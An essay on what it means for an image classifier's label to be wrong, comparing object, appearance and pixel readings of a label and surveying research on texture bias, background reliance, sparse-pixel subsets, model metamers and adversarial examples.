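# What makes an image classifier's label wrong, and whether the classifier itself can supply the standard

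## What it means to say that a classifier's label is wrong

An image classifier is a computer program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "rabbit", "squirrel" or "lamp". These programs sort photo collections, flag medical scans and help cars recognise road signs. Engineers judge them by their error rate, counting an error whenever the program's label differs from the one a person recorded for the picture.

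It is harder to say what the program got wrong. It computes its label from pixel values alone, and may be responding to a fur texture or grassy background that usually comes with rabbits. Whether "rabbit" is then a false label depends on what the label means, and on what, if anything, gives a program's output meaning independently of the people who read it. Philosophers have long asked the more general question of how a physical state can be about something and be wrong about it.

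### How a classifier arrives at "rabbit"

CIFAR-100, a public collection of small labelled photographs, has a "rabbit" class. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes the collection, which he built with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. Each of its 100 classes has 500 pictures for training a classifier and 100 for testing it. A picture is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has one number for red, one for green and one for blue, so the whole picture is a list of 3,072 numbers. The class is also stored as a number, and the word "rabbit" appears only in a separate file that matches class numbers to English names.

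Suppose an engineer adds a class of toaster pictures to this collection and trains a classifier on the result. The classifier is a neural network, which is made of layers of small mathematical functions. Each function multiplies numbers from the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights and passes its result on. The network takes in an image's 3,072 pixel values and outputs one score for each label.

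A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if a classifier had only three labels and gave a picture a score of 3 for "rabbit", 2 for "squirrel" and 0 for "toaster", the probability of "rabbit" would be e³ / (e³ + e² + e⁰), or about 0.705. The probability of "squirrel" would be about 0.259, and that of "toaster" about 0.035. The program prints the label with the highest probability, which is always the label with the highest score.

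Training sets a network's weights. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021), a book on what the outputs of AI systems mean, illustrates the procedure with an invented credit-scoring network. The network's programmers start with millions of past cases scored by human assessors. They run each case through the network, measure how far its output is from the human score, and let the program make small changes to its weights that would have reduced the gap. They repeat this many times. Cappelen and Dever add that, with a different set of cases, the same starting program could have ended up predicting people's favourite films.

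For pictures, the usual measure of the gap is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded label. If a person recorded "rabbit" for the picture above, the loss is about 0.35; if they recorded "squirrel", it is about 1.35. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, works out how fast the loss changes as each label's score changes. The rate is the label's probability, minus one if it is the recorded label. With "rabbit" recorded, the rates are −0.295 for "rabbit", 0.259 for "squirrel" and 0.035 for "toaster". Training moves each score in the direction opposite to the sign of its rate, so the score for "rabbit" goes up and the other two go down. Another textbook, *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), notes that every score appears in the denominator of softmax, so raising one label's probability lowers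 the rest.

Training uses only each picture's pixel values and recorded label, so if someone has labelled a hamster "rabbit", training still adjusts the weights to favour "rabbit" for that picture. Once training stops, the classifier is a fixed rule that assigns a label to every possible array of pixel values. The engineer then runs it on the test pictures and counts how often its label differs from the recorded one. Krizhevsky reports a test error of 18 per cent for one early network on CIFAR-10, a related collection with ten classes, which means that the labels differed for 18 of every 100 test pictures.

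### Three readings of one label

In Cappelen and Dever's credit example, a bank turns down Lucie's application because the network has given her a score of 550. She wants to know what the number means and, when the bank tells her it measures her creditworthiness, what makes it mean that. Both questions also apply to the printed word "rabbit", which has at least three possible meanings.

On the object reading, the label "rabbit" is right if the thing in the picture is a rabbit, a living animal, and wrong otherwise.

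On the appearance reading, the label is true of any image that people would say looks like a picture of a rabbit. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks, raises the same choice between readings with the question of whether a vision model represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things.

The pixel reading takes its standard from the trained classifier. The classifier labels some pixel arrays "rabbit" and not others. On this reading, the label is true of any array that has the property shared by the arrays labeled "rabbit", which is called property S. The name comes from Cappelen and Dever, who imagine a network called StopSignDetector with a light that blinks when it is shown certain photographs. They argue that the most anyone can safely claim is that the network detects some structural property of photographs,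 probably one too complicated for a human mind to grasp. They discuss property S in reply to a critic who would rather not talk about meaning at all, and they do not adopt it as their own account of what such outputs mean.

The table applies the three readings to five invented outputs. For the picture labeled "toaster", the readings concern toasters, toaster-like images, and the property that triggers that label.

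| Picture | Label | Object reading | Appearance reading | Pixel reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A live rabbit | "rabbit" | right | right | right |
| A plush rabbit | "rabbit" | wrong | right | right |
| A rabbit photo with changes too small for people to see | "toaster" | wrong | wrong | right |
| Visual static | "rabbit" | wrong | wrong | right |
| An empty meadow | "rabbit" | wrong | wrong | right |

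Someone who looked only at the live rabbit could not tell the readings apart. The plush toy separates the object reading from the appearance reading. The altered photograph is an example of a well-known class, adversarial pictures, and most people would simply call the output a misclassification. Cappelen and Dever note that calling it that already assumes an answer about what the system detects.

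Every output in the last column is right, and the same would be true for any other picture. Property S is whatever the arrays that get the label have in common, so any array that gets the label has property S by definition. A working classifier therefore never errs on the pixel reading. A damaged memory chip could make a machine print "lamp" when its weights and the arithmetic yield "rabbit", but that is a fault in carrying out the rule, and an engineer could find it without considering what the picture shows.

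The pixel reading also rules out disagreement between classifiers. Two networks trained on the same pictures, with some randomness in the training, can sort new pictures slightly differently, and Cappelen and Dever take this to show that the networks detect different properties. If one network labels a blurry photograph "rabbit" and the other labels it "hamster", at least one of them is wrong on the object reading. On the pixel reading, each label stands for a different property, the photograph has both, and the labels do not conflict. Retraining could not correct a mistake either, because it would only change which property a label stands for.

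The appearance reading stays distinct only if "rabbit-like" means like a rabbit to human viewers, or to some other judge apart from the network. If it meant similar to rabbit pictures by the network's own measure, static that the network puts among the rabbits would count as rabbit-like, and the verdicts in the middle column would begin to match those in the last.

### Content, correctness and misrepresentation

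Philosophers call what a state or a label is about, or what it means, its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains content as what someone says, thinks, believes or hopes for. A correctness condition is what must be the case for a state with that content to be right. The encyclopedia's entry on a rival family of theories, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), gives the example of the belief that today is sunny, which is true if today is sunny. The belief that today is hot might be false on the same day, because truth depends on both the content and the world. Each row of the table holds the world fixed and varies the content, so the verdict can change from "wrong" to "right" without any change to the picture or the program.

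A state misrepresents something when it presents that thing as what it is not. Many philosophers treat the capacity to misrepresent as a test of whether a state has content. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), which asks how the internal states of large AI models could refer to the world, counts the possibility of getting things wrong as part of being a representation. Some signs lack this capacity. Smoke in an untouched forest means fire in the sense that where there is smoke there was fire, and nothing can mean fire falsely in that sense. Similarly, tree rings indicate age as long as the weather is normal. A tree that adds no ring in a bad year has an unusual history, but its rings do not misrepresent its age. The label "rabbit" resembles these signs on the pixel reading, because being caused by static makes it unusual but does not by itself make it false.

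The amount of information in a state also doesn't settle whether it misrepresents. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several sciences use the word "representation", describes a person who puts on prismatic glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer reaches left for an object on the right. A natural explanation is that the visual system misrepresents where things are, even though the wearer's internal states depend on the scene as reliably as anyone else's do. The review also discusses people who see faces in electric outlets. If a brain area responds in the same way to faces and to outlets, its response carries good information that a face or a face-like object is present. If that is its content, responding to an outlet is not a mistake. (This is one form of the disjunction problem.) It becomes a mistake once we assume that the area serves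 a task, such as identifying other humans. The same reasoning applies to the plush rabbit.

A network can also misrepresent its inputs internally, before it outputs a label. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a hypothetical network that almost follows a simple procedure for telling whether shapes are the same. On certain inputs, an internal state treats two different things as alike, and the network then outputs the wrong label. The paper argues that it is natural to say the internal state misrepresents the inputs, and perhaps that this helps explain the wrong label. That explanation seems right, but it takes for granted which label was wrong.

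The readings also differ in how far from the program they place the thing that the label is about. Light bounces off a rabbit, passes through a lens and falls on a sensor, which produces an array of numbers from which the program computes a label. Philosophers call the links close to the system proximal and those further out distal. All of them help cause the label, so causation alone does not determine which one the label is about. Landau and Keren (2026) make this point in *The Concept of Representation in ML* about a brain state caused by a dog, by the light it reflects and by the image on the retina. Machine-learning engineers seldom need to decide which link an encoding is about. As Landau and Keren describe their usage, "representation" means an internal encoding that a model can use for some operation, and an encoding can be useful even if no one has said what would make it false.

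Error is impossible only when the classifier's own response defines the property that the label attributes. The object reading is distal and the pixel reading is proximal, but being proximal does not by itself rule out error. Someone could take "rabbit" to be true of the arrays that a camera would produce if it pointed at a rabbit. That content is as proximal as property S, but labeling static "rabbit" would still be an error.

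One could also treat the label as having no content, which Cappelen and Dever call the No-Content-Just-Evidence view. On this view, a user treats the blinking light as evidence that a stop sign is present, much as a doctor treats a rash as evidence of measles, and evidence can mislead without being false. They reply that the user needs some reason to expect the light and the stop signs to occur together in new photographs, and training shows only that property S sorted most of the old ones correctly. They conjecture that a full account of when a detector is reliable would come close to being a theory of content.

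### Wrong from whose perspective

People readily supply a standard by which the labels for the plush rabbit and the meadow are wrong. Whether those labels are also wrong by a standard of the classifier's own is a separate question. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a published conversation about what the insides of neural networks represent, a speaker named Steve considers a classifier that labels a raccoon as a cat. He argues that people can call this misrepresentation only because they already assume the program should pick out real cats. He compares it with a false sentence in Wikipedia, which misrepresents the world through the people who read it. A theory of how matter comes to have content should explain how a state can be wrong "by its own lights".

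That phrase, like "from its own perspective", covers three different demands.

Independence requires that facts about the system and its history fix the standard, whatever observers want. Road signs don't meet this requirement, because a red octagon tells drivers to stop only by an arrangement that people could change. Philosophers call such meaning derived. To test a classifier for independence, suppose its owner decides tomorrow to use it for sorting plush toys. If its label for the plush rabbit then stops being an error, the standard was the owner's. If the label is still an error because of how the network came to be as it is, the standard is independent. The test is harder to apply than it looks, since people chose the pictures and labels in the classifier's history, and a theorist has to say whether those choices count as facts about the system or as more observers' wishes.

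Detection requires the system to be able to register, through its own processing and without an outside judge, that it has failed the standard. Experience requires a subject, meaning someone or something to whom the picture seems to show a rabbit.

A view can grant one of these and refuse another, because they concern different facts. Biology offers an example of independence without detection. According to the teleological theories surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin because past pineal glands were selected for doing so. A damaged gland that secretes none is failing at its function, even if nothing in it registers the failure. "Failing" is descriptive here, and defenders of these theories hold that it implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. Calling a label "wrong" can be descriptive in the same way.

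It is easy to build a classifier that detects when its labels break a rule but does not supply the rule itself. For example, an engineer could add a rule that an object must keep its label from one video frame to the next, and have the program raise a flag when "rabbit" changes to "toaster". The program detects the violation by itself, but the engineer chose the rule and can delete it.

Cappelen and Dever set consciousness aside at the start of their book and argue that AI systems can have outputs with content. They look outside the network for what fixes that content, such as the network's causal history, and hold that nobody will find it by inspecting the internal computation. If they are right, a standard could apply to a classifier that has no experience and no access to the facts that set the standard. A philosopher who thinks that all content begins in conscious experience would reject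 the argument because it sets consciousness aside. Even a human being, with experience and an independent standard, can miss an error. Someone who takes a small fox for a cat has a false belief and may never find out.

On the pixel reading, the standard is independent of what anyone wants, because the trained weights completely determine property S. But no output of a working classifier can fail that standard, so there are no errors to detect. On the object reading, the classifier makes many errors, but it is hard to say what makes rabbits the standard, other than the people who wanted a rabbit detector.

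## What image classifiers' categories follow

Landgrebe and Smith argue that image classifiers pick up only surface statistics, which are regularities in pixel values that correlate with a category but don't determine what belongs to it. In their example from *Making AI Meaningful Again* (2019), a network tells cows from cars by the green grass behind a typical cow and the grey asphalt behind a typical car. They conclude that such networks "do not learn what the images are about".

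This combines two claims that need different kinds of support. Experiments can test which pixel patterns trigger a label, but even a complete list of those patterns might not settle what the label is about.

### Filtered pictures

Landgrebe and Smith attribute the grass and asphalt example to Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, but that experiment was about visual detail, not backgrounds. It used the Fourier transform, a mathematical procedure that breaks a picture into waves of brightness. Coarse waves carry the broad patches of light and dark, and fine waves carry sharp edges and grain. Jo and Bengio removed some of the waves from every picture in CIFAR-10, the ten-class collection, and rebuilt the pictures from the rest. One filter removed the finest waves, and the other removed about a tenth of all waves, chosen at random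 but the same for every picture. They did not tailor the changes to a particular picture or network, as people do when they make adversarial pictures.

The filtered pictures look degraded, but the objects in them are still easy to recognise. Jo and Bengio support this with examples printed in their paper, but they did not test it on people.

They then trained a 200-layer network on each version of the collection and tested each network on every version. The table gives the percentage of test pictures each network got wrong, taking the recorded labels as correct, though some labels in such collections are mistaken.

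| Training pictures | Tested on originals | Tested without fine waves | Tested without random waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.22 | 23.37 | 11.26 |
| Without fine waves | 6.35 | 7.07 | 17.09 |
| Without random waves | 6.47 | 34.19 | 5.90 |
| All three kinds | 5.37 | 7.25 | 6.30 |

The network trained on ordinary photographs made about 18 more errors per hundred pictures after a filter removed the fine waves. These are errors on the object reading, because the filter did not change what was in front of the camera. They are also errors on the appearance reading, as long as people still see the same thing in the picture. They are not errors on the pixel reading, but they show that property S depends partly on detail that people can do without.

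Jo and Bengio take their results as evidence that networks tend to learn surface statistics instead of "high level abstractions". Their results support a weaker claim, because the same network still labelled about 77 per cent of the pictures without fine waves correctly, where guessing would get 10 per cent. A network trained without fine waves did nearly as well on the originals as one trained with them, so a classifier can work without fine waves. Training on all three kinds of picture almost closed the gap.

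Jo and Bengio doubt that even this last network learned the concepts. They suspect it acquired a superficial tolerance for the filters it had been exposed to, and that some other filter might produce a new gap. They may well be right, but if a good result can always be attributed to superficial tolerance, no set of test results could show that a network had learned an abstraction, which makes their hypothesis hard to test.

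### Texture and shape

The best-known claim about what image classifiers respond to is that they classify by texture. It comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which studied convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. The researchers used a program that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One typical result was a tabby cat covered in elephant skin, which a standard network called ResNet-50 labelled "Indian elephant" with a probability of about 64 per cent.

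The full test had 1,280 such hybrids, made from 16 everyday categories. People looked at each one for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on a category. The researchers scored people and networks by "shape bias", the proportion of answers matching the shape among those that matched either the shape or the texture. For example, if a network gives 15 hybrids the label of the shape, 45 the label of the texture and 40 some other label, its shape bias is 15 / (15 + 45), or 25 per cent.

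People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent, compared with 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50 and between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent for three other networks.

The participants were told that there was "no right or wrong answer", which seems fair for these pictures. On the object reading, it is unclear which label is right for a hybrid made from a photograph of a cat and a photograph of an elephant's skin. "Elephant" is wrong on the appearance reading, because people nearly always label these pictures by shape.

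Geirhos and colleagues also showed that the preference for texture over shape depends on the training pictures. They repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent. Ordinary ImageNet does little to make a network use shape. A network that could use only patches of nine by nine pixels had the recorded label among its top five for 70 per cent of ordinary test pictures, against about 93 per cent for a standard ResNet-50. A patch network trained and tested on the repainted pictures reached only 10 per cent.

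Later work disputes the texture result, mostly because of how the researchers made the hybrids. Repainting covers the background as well as the object, so texture fills more of the picture than shape does. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture from the background and found that this alone raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did. The supposed texture cue also carries outlines, and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) traces them in hybrids where that cue is partly a shape.

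Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make both complaints and add that the human participants clicked buttons showing silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. They also object to forcing a network to choose between two cues, because it may follow the more conspicuous one even if it depends more on the other in ordinary photographs.

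So they removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. To break up shape, they cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A coarse grid destroys the overall outline, and a finer grid also breaks up smaller parts such as ears and wheels. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people and 12 networks classified versions of 800 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each kept.

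| | Coarse shuffle | Fine shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Shuffling leaves the texture inside each square intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have stayed accurate on the finely shuffled images and lost accuracy on the smoothed ones. ResNet-50 did the opposite. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depends on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts.

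This is decent evidence against the simple texture explanation, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Smoothing only weakens texture, and shuffling adds straight edges between squares that could cause errors for reasons unrelated to shape. Jo and Bengio's results make that worry serious, since their networks lost accuracy on unfamiliar pictures in which the objects kept their shapes. A ResNet-50 had also labelled most of the 800 photographs with great confidence, so they aren't a random sample.

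The bottom row of the table, for CLIP, is the closest to the human one. CLIP learns to match photographs with their captions, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that captions make it rely more on what a picture shows and less on low-level cues. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also reports that, on small hybrid pictures, standard networks mostly followed texture, while networks trained with guidance from language moved markedly towards shape. Language may not be necessary for this shift, since *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports greater reliance on shape after training modelled on how human vision develops. Modern training doesn't always help, as the row for MobileNetV3 shows.

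The features a classifier relies on also depend on the subject of the pictures. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 relied heavily on texture when trained on aerial and satellite photographs, and that it relied on colour when trained on several medical collections. They point out that many classes of land, such as fields and residential areas, are themselves texture-like. For a label like "field", relying on texture may therefore be close to relying on what makes something a field. Whether a regularity counts as superficial depends on the category and cannot be determined from the pixels alone.

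### Backgrounds

Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, tested Microsoft Azure's image-labelling service and found that it applied the label "sheep" to green, treeless landscapes with no sheep in them. It labelled sheep indoors as cats and sheep on leashes as dogs. Her post, which Nautilus reprinted as *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018), gives striking examples but does not count how often the service was right.

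*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) found a similar weakness in controlled tests. It used pictures from twenty camera traps, which are cameras that an animal sets off by its heat or movement. Classifiers did poorly on pictures from places that were not in their training set. The paper also shows that a recognition system missed cows on a beach, and that its most confident labels were "no person", "water" and "beach".

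*Noise or Signal* (2020) separated objects from their backgrounds and found that networks could often work out the recorded label from the background alone. It also compared accuracy on objects pasted onto new backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from a random class, and called the difference the background gap. Since both sets contain pasted objects, flaws left by the cutting and pasting should affect them about equally. A positive gap means that the classifier's label depends partly on something other than the object.

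Azure's label "sheep" is wrong on both the object reading and the appearance reading, regardless of why the service produced it. The label "rabbit" for the empty meadow was also wrong on both readings.

A fall in accuracy on unusual backgrounds, though, is weak evidence about what a model used, and it can lead people to overestimate the role of backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested versions of CLIP on pictures of animals with "easy" and "hard" backgrounds. The models mislabelled 32.1 per cent of the easy pictures and 46.6 per cent of the hard ones, but when the researchers traced which regions of each picture had driven the label, they could attribute only about 6 per cent to background in either set. In many of the other errors, the models confused similar classes.

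One remedy is to remove the background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) studies how object recognition declines as semantic distance (difference in meaning) grows. Its control images show the object alone on plain black, white or random noise. If a model still gives the right label, the object's own pixels were enough to identify it.

Larger models that answer questions about pictures in words have the same problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) started from mistakes that OpenAI's GPT-4o had made on existing tests and kept those that a misleading association seemed to have caused. The resulting test has 1,364 multiple-choice questions covering 124 kinds of association. The best of 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, answered 37.1 per cent correctly. Because the researchers built the test from failures, the score does not measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use. Further training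 on artificial examples raised accuracy to 78.4 per cent, including on kinds of association that the training had left out.

### A few scattered pixels

People can at least see and name a background. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest part of an image that would keep its label, whether or not that part made sense to anyone. Their program blanks out pixels in steps, each time choosing those whose removal least reduces the network's confidence. It ends with a small set of unaltered pixels that the network still gives the same label with at least 99 per cent probability.

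For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the set averaged less than 5 per cent of the picture's pixels, or about 50 out of 1,024. Four people tried to sort pictures reduced to 5 per cent of their pixels and got 19.2 per cent right. Guessing would get 10 per cent right, and people score about 94 per cent on whole pictures.

On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed about 9 per cent of an image's pixels on average to reach 90 per cent confidence, and many of those pixels lay outside the object. It still assigned the label "pizza" based on the shape of the plate and the table around it, and "traffic light" based on pieces of sky.

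The pixels that are enough for one network to classify a picture are rarely enough for another. One CIFAR-10 network was 94.8 per cent accurate on pictures reduced to the pixels that were enough for it. A second network of the same design, trained on the same photographs from a different random start, was 25.8 per cent accurate on those reduced pictures. This supports Cappelen and Dever's suggestion that two such networks detect different properties, even though both classify whole photographs well.

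Carter and colleagues argue that the sparse pixels carry real statistical patterns of the collection. When they trained new networks on only the reduced pictures, the networks were about as accurate on reduced test pictures as ordinary networks are on whole ones. But the researchers had used the original network to select pixels that supported the label it had already predicted, so the selection itself may reveal the label to a new network. When they kept a random 5 per cent of the pixels instead, new networks reached only about 50 per cent accuracy, which is still five times better than guessing.

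Suppose one of these pictures keeps only 50 pixels of a photograph of a bird, and the network still labels it "bird". The label is right on the object reading if we count what remains as a picture of the bird that stood in front of the camera. It is wrong on the appearance reading, because hardly anyone would say that the pixels look like a bird. So a label can be true of an object even when the network bases it on features that no person could use to recognise that object.

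### Pictures that a network treats as equivalent

Carter's group removed pixels from real photographs. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead started from noise and built pictures that produced the same response in a network as a photograph did. They call these pictures model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that look identical to people.

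The researchers run the photograph, say of a bear, through a network and record the numbers that one layer produces. They then feed in random static and adjust its pixels, without changing the network's weights, until that layer produces nearly the same numbers. Every later layer depends on this one, so their outputs are also nearly the same and the network labels the static "bear". Unlike an adversarial picture, the adjusted static has to keep the original label.

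People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. Metamers matched at an early layer still looked much like the photograph, but those matched at the last layers mostly resembled noise, and people sorted them little better than chance. This happened for all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments.

Several obvious explanations for the mismatch failed. Training on Geirhos's repainted pictures makes a network rely more on shape, but it did not make the metamers easier for people to recognise. Networks trained without category labels produced similar noise. Training on adversarial pictures did help, but people still recognised the late metamers less well than photographs. Much of the mismatch also seems peculiar to each network, because other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise.

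The label "bear" on such a picture is wrong on the object reading and the appearance reading, like the "rabbit" printed for visual static. Metamers therefore show that property S extends far beyond pictures of bears. They don't show that the network does badly on real bears. A camera would almost never produce one of these arrays, so a network could accept any number of them and still label every photograph in a zoo correctly. The pixel subsets and the metamers of Feather and colleagues are evidence about the outer edge of a category, while the filtered and pasted pictures test it closer to ordinary use. (Patterns that predict a label well but that a tiny alteration can reverse, known as non-robust features, are a related finding.)

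### What triggers a label and what it is about

The premise that classifiers follow surface statistics is partly right. Fine detail, backgrounds and meaningless scatterings of pixels can all affect or determine a label. An object's shape also matters, more than researchers thought in 2018, though how much depends on the training. No experiment found that classifiers in general ignore the object.

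Even if the premise were entirely right, Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion would follow only if a label could be about nothing except the patterns that trigger it. The way people use words is a problem for that principle. A woman who glimpses a garden ornament at dusk and says "rabbit" is responding to an outline, but she has still said something false, because "rabbit" means the animal and not the looks by which she usually recognises it.

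People rely on other surface cues as well. Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, compares image classifiers with psychologists' findings about human categories. Shape is central to human recognition, but people also use the surrounding scene, especially when they have little time. A person who uses the background to identify a sheep is still applying a label about sheep, so using the background doesn't by itself prevent a classifier's label from being about sheep.

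The comparison has limits because, as Mueller notes, people also sort things by rules, purpose and theories. For example, they count a dolphin as a mammal although it looks like a fish. Landgrebe and Smith cite evidence that children as young as three think an object's insides matter to what kind of thing it is. A standard image classifier has only the pixels to go on. Someone could argue that a person's word is about rabbits because of this extra knowledge, and that a network's label lacks content without it. Landgrebe and Smith say something close to this when they trace human meaning to capacities built in by evolution. But this is a theory of what content requires, and we cannot test it by measuring how often a network mislabels filtered photographs.

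The paper defines meaning as the relevance to action and thought that humans attribute to what they sense. On that definition, a network could not have meanings of its own however well its labels tracked cows, so the conclusion follows without the examples of grass and asphalt.

The same gap would remain if the experiments had come out the other way. If a network printed "rabbit" for every photograph of a live rabbit and for no other photograph ever taken, including those of plush toys, its record would fit the object reading perfectly. But it would also fit the pixel reading, and the two readings would still differ over the first photograph that broke this pattern. Mueller suspects that when a classifier's categories resemble human ones, people have often "smuggled in" the resemblance through the training pictures they chose and labelled.

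## Whether a picture altered to change the label is misclassified

The best-known adversarial picture began as a photograph of a panda, which a network labelled "panda". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a pattern too faint for people to notice, and the same network then labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, notes that the network had labelled the pattern alone "nematode", with low confidence. The label "gibbon" therefore came from the way the pattern combined with the photograph, not from a faint image of a gibbon in the pattern.

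Most people would say the network made a mistake. But perhaps its category "gibbon" had always included pictures like this one, and nobody had come across one before.

### Pictures that look the same

Kamberov shows in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* that there can't be a general rule that inputs that look alike should get the same label, though it seems that the two pandas should. He calls two inputs Doppelgängers if a person cannot tell them apart, and asks when a classifier could always give both inputs in such a pair the same label.

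Sometimes no classifier can give the same label to every pair of things that look identical to people. Suppose people cannot distinguish two lamps that differ in brightness by less than 2 per cent. In a row of 40 lamps, each about 1.8 per cent brighter than the one before, the last is twice as bright as the first. A classifier that labels the first lamp "dim" and the last "bright" has to switch labels between two neighbouring lamps that look identical, and more training would only change where it switches.

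Both versions of the panda picture plainly look like a panda and nothing like a gibbon, so the panda is not a borderline case like the lamps. But the lamps show that two identical-looking pictures can get different labels without either label being false. People can also see a mistake when the alteration is visible. Kamberov notes that people can easily tell most known adversarial pictures from the originals, and Buckner describes a stop sign with stickers on it that a recognition system classified as a yield sign. The labels on these altered pictures seem wrong because they don't fit what the pictures show, which brings back the problem of what the labels mean.

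### The StopSignDetector argument

Cappelen and Dever object to the word "misclassification". Their StopSignDetector learned from two piles of photographs, one with stop signs and one without. Its light now blinks for most photographs in the first pile and few in the second. The property it detects, S, need not be the property of picturing a stop sign, because many other properties would sort the two piles in nearly the same way.

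Altered pictures show that S differs from stop signs. A little coloured tape on the sign, a slight rotation or a faint layer of pixels can keep the light from blinking at a stop sign, or make it blink at something else. These are misclassifications only if the machine was a stop sign detector. If it was a detector of S, the alterations help show what S is.

Cappelen and Dever reject a possible defense of the machine, that it counts as a stop sign detector because its light and stop signs reliably go together. They argue that a past correlation is reliable only if some causal structure will make it hold in new cases. We know of a causal connection between S and the light. They think this connection displaces the one we wanted, between stop signs and the light, and leaves only a "coincidental convergence" of S and stop signs in the training pictures.

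This last step goes too far. A stop sign reflects light into a camera, the camera produces an array with property S, and the array makes the light blink. The connection between S and the light could therefore be part of the connection between stop signs and the light, rather than an alternative to it. Engineers also test classifiers on pictures they kept out of training, where a coincidental match would tend to fail. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that the argument is not conclusive. But their point about the word "misclassification" still holds, because a reliable causal chain from signs to the light doesn't determine which link the light is about.

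### Robust and non-robust features

Experiments can at least test whether the patterns behind altered pictures match real categories only by coincidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the match is often not a coincidence. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether it is a visible feature such as ears or a tail or a pattern that people cannot see.

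The paper defines its terms for a choice between two labels. Let y be +1 if the recorded label is "rabbit" and −1 if it is "toaster". A feature f is any function that turns a pixel array x into a number, scaled so that over all the pictures its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, which means that for some ρ greater than 0

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

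where E stands for the average over pictures. It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree with the label after someone has made the most damaging permitted alteration δ to every picture, so that for some γ greater than 0

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful feature is non-robust if it fails the second test.

Suppose a feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the label in 80 per cent of pictures. Then y · f(x) averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the feature is useful. If a permitted alteration can lower y · f(x) by at most 0.2, the worst-case average is 0.4 and the feature is robust. If an alteration can lower it by 1.5, the worst-case average is −0.9 and the feature is non-robust, because a small change to each picture can make the feature point to the wrong label.

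Researchers decide which alterations to allow, usually ones that people would barely notice. Whether a feature counts as non-robust therefore depends on which pictures people consider nearly the same.

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple mathematical model in which the pictures of each class form a bell-shaped cloud around an average. For example, a faint stripe pattern might have an average strength of 0.01 in rabbit pictures and −0.01 in toaster pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.002, while brightness averages 0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The gap between the classes is ten standard deviations for the stripes and only one for brightness, so a network trained for accuracy should rely mostly on the stripes. But changing the stripes by 0.02 gives a typical rabbit picture the stripes of a typical toaster picture. The network is vulnerable in this model because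 a change that is small in pixel values can be large compared with how much the data normally vary.

### Training on labels that look wrong

If invisible patterns predict categories, a network should be able to learn the categories from those patterns alone. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class for each photograph in a labelled collection, altered the photograph slightly until a standard network assigned it that class, and recorded the new class as the correct label. A photograph that any person would still recognise as a dog might now be labelled "cat".

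They then trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on unaltered photographs with their usual labels. In one version of the experiment, they chose each new class at random. In the other, the old class determined the new one, so every dog might become a "cat" and every cat a "frog". The table gives the percentage of unaltered test photographs that the new networks labelled correctly.

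| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Nine groups of ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with a random new class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
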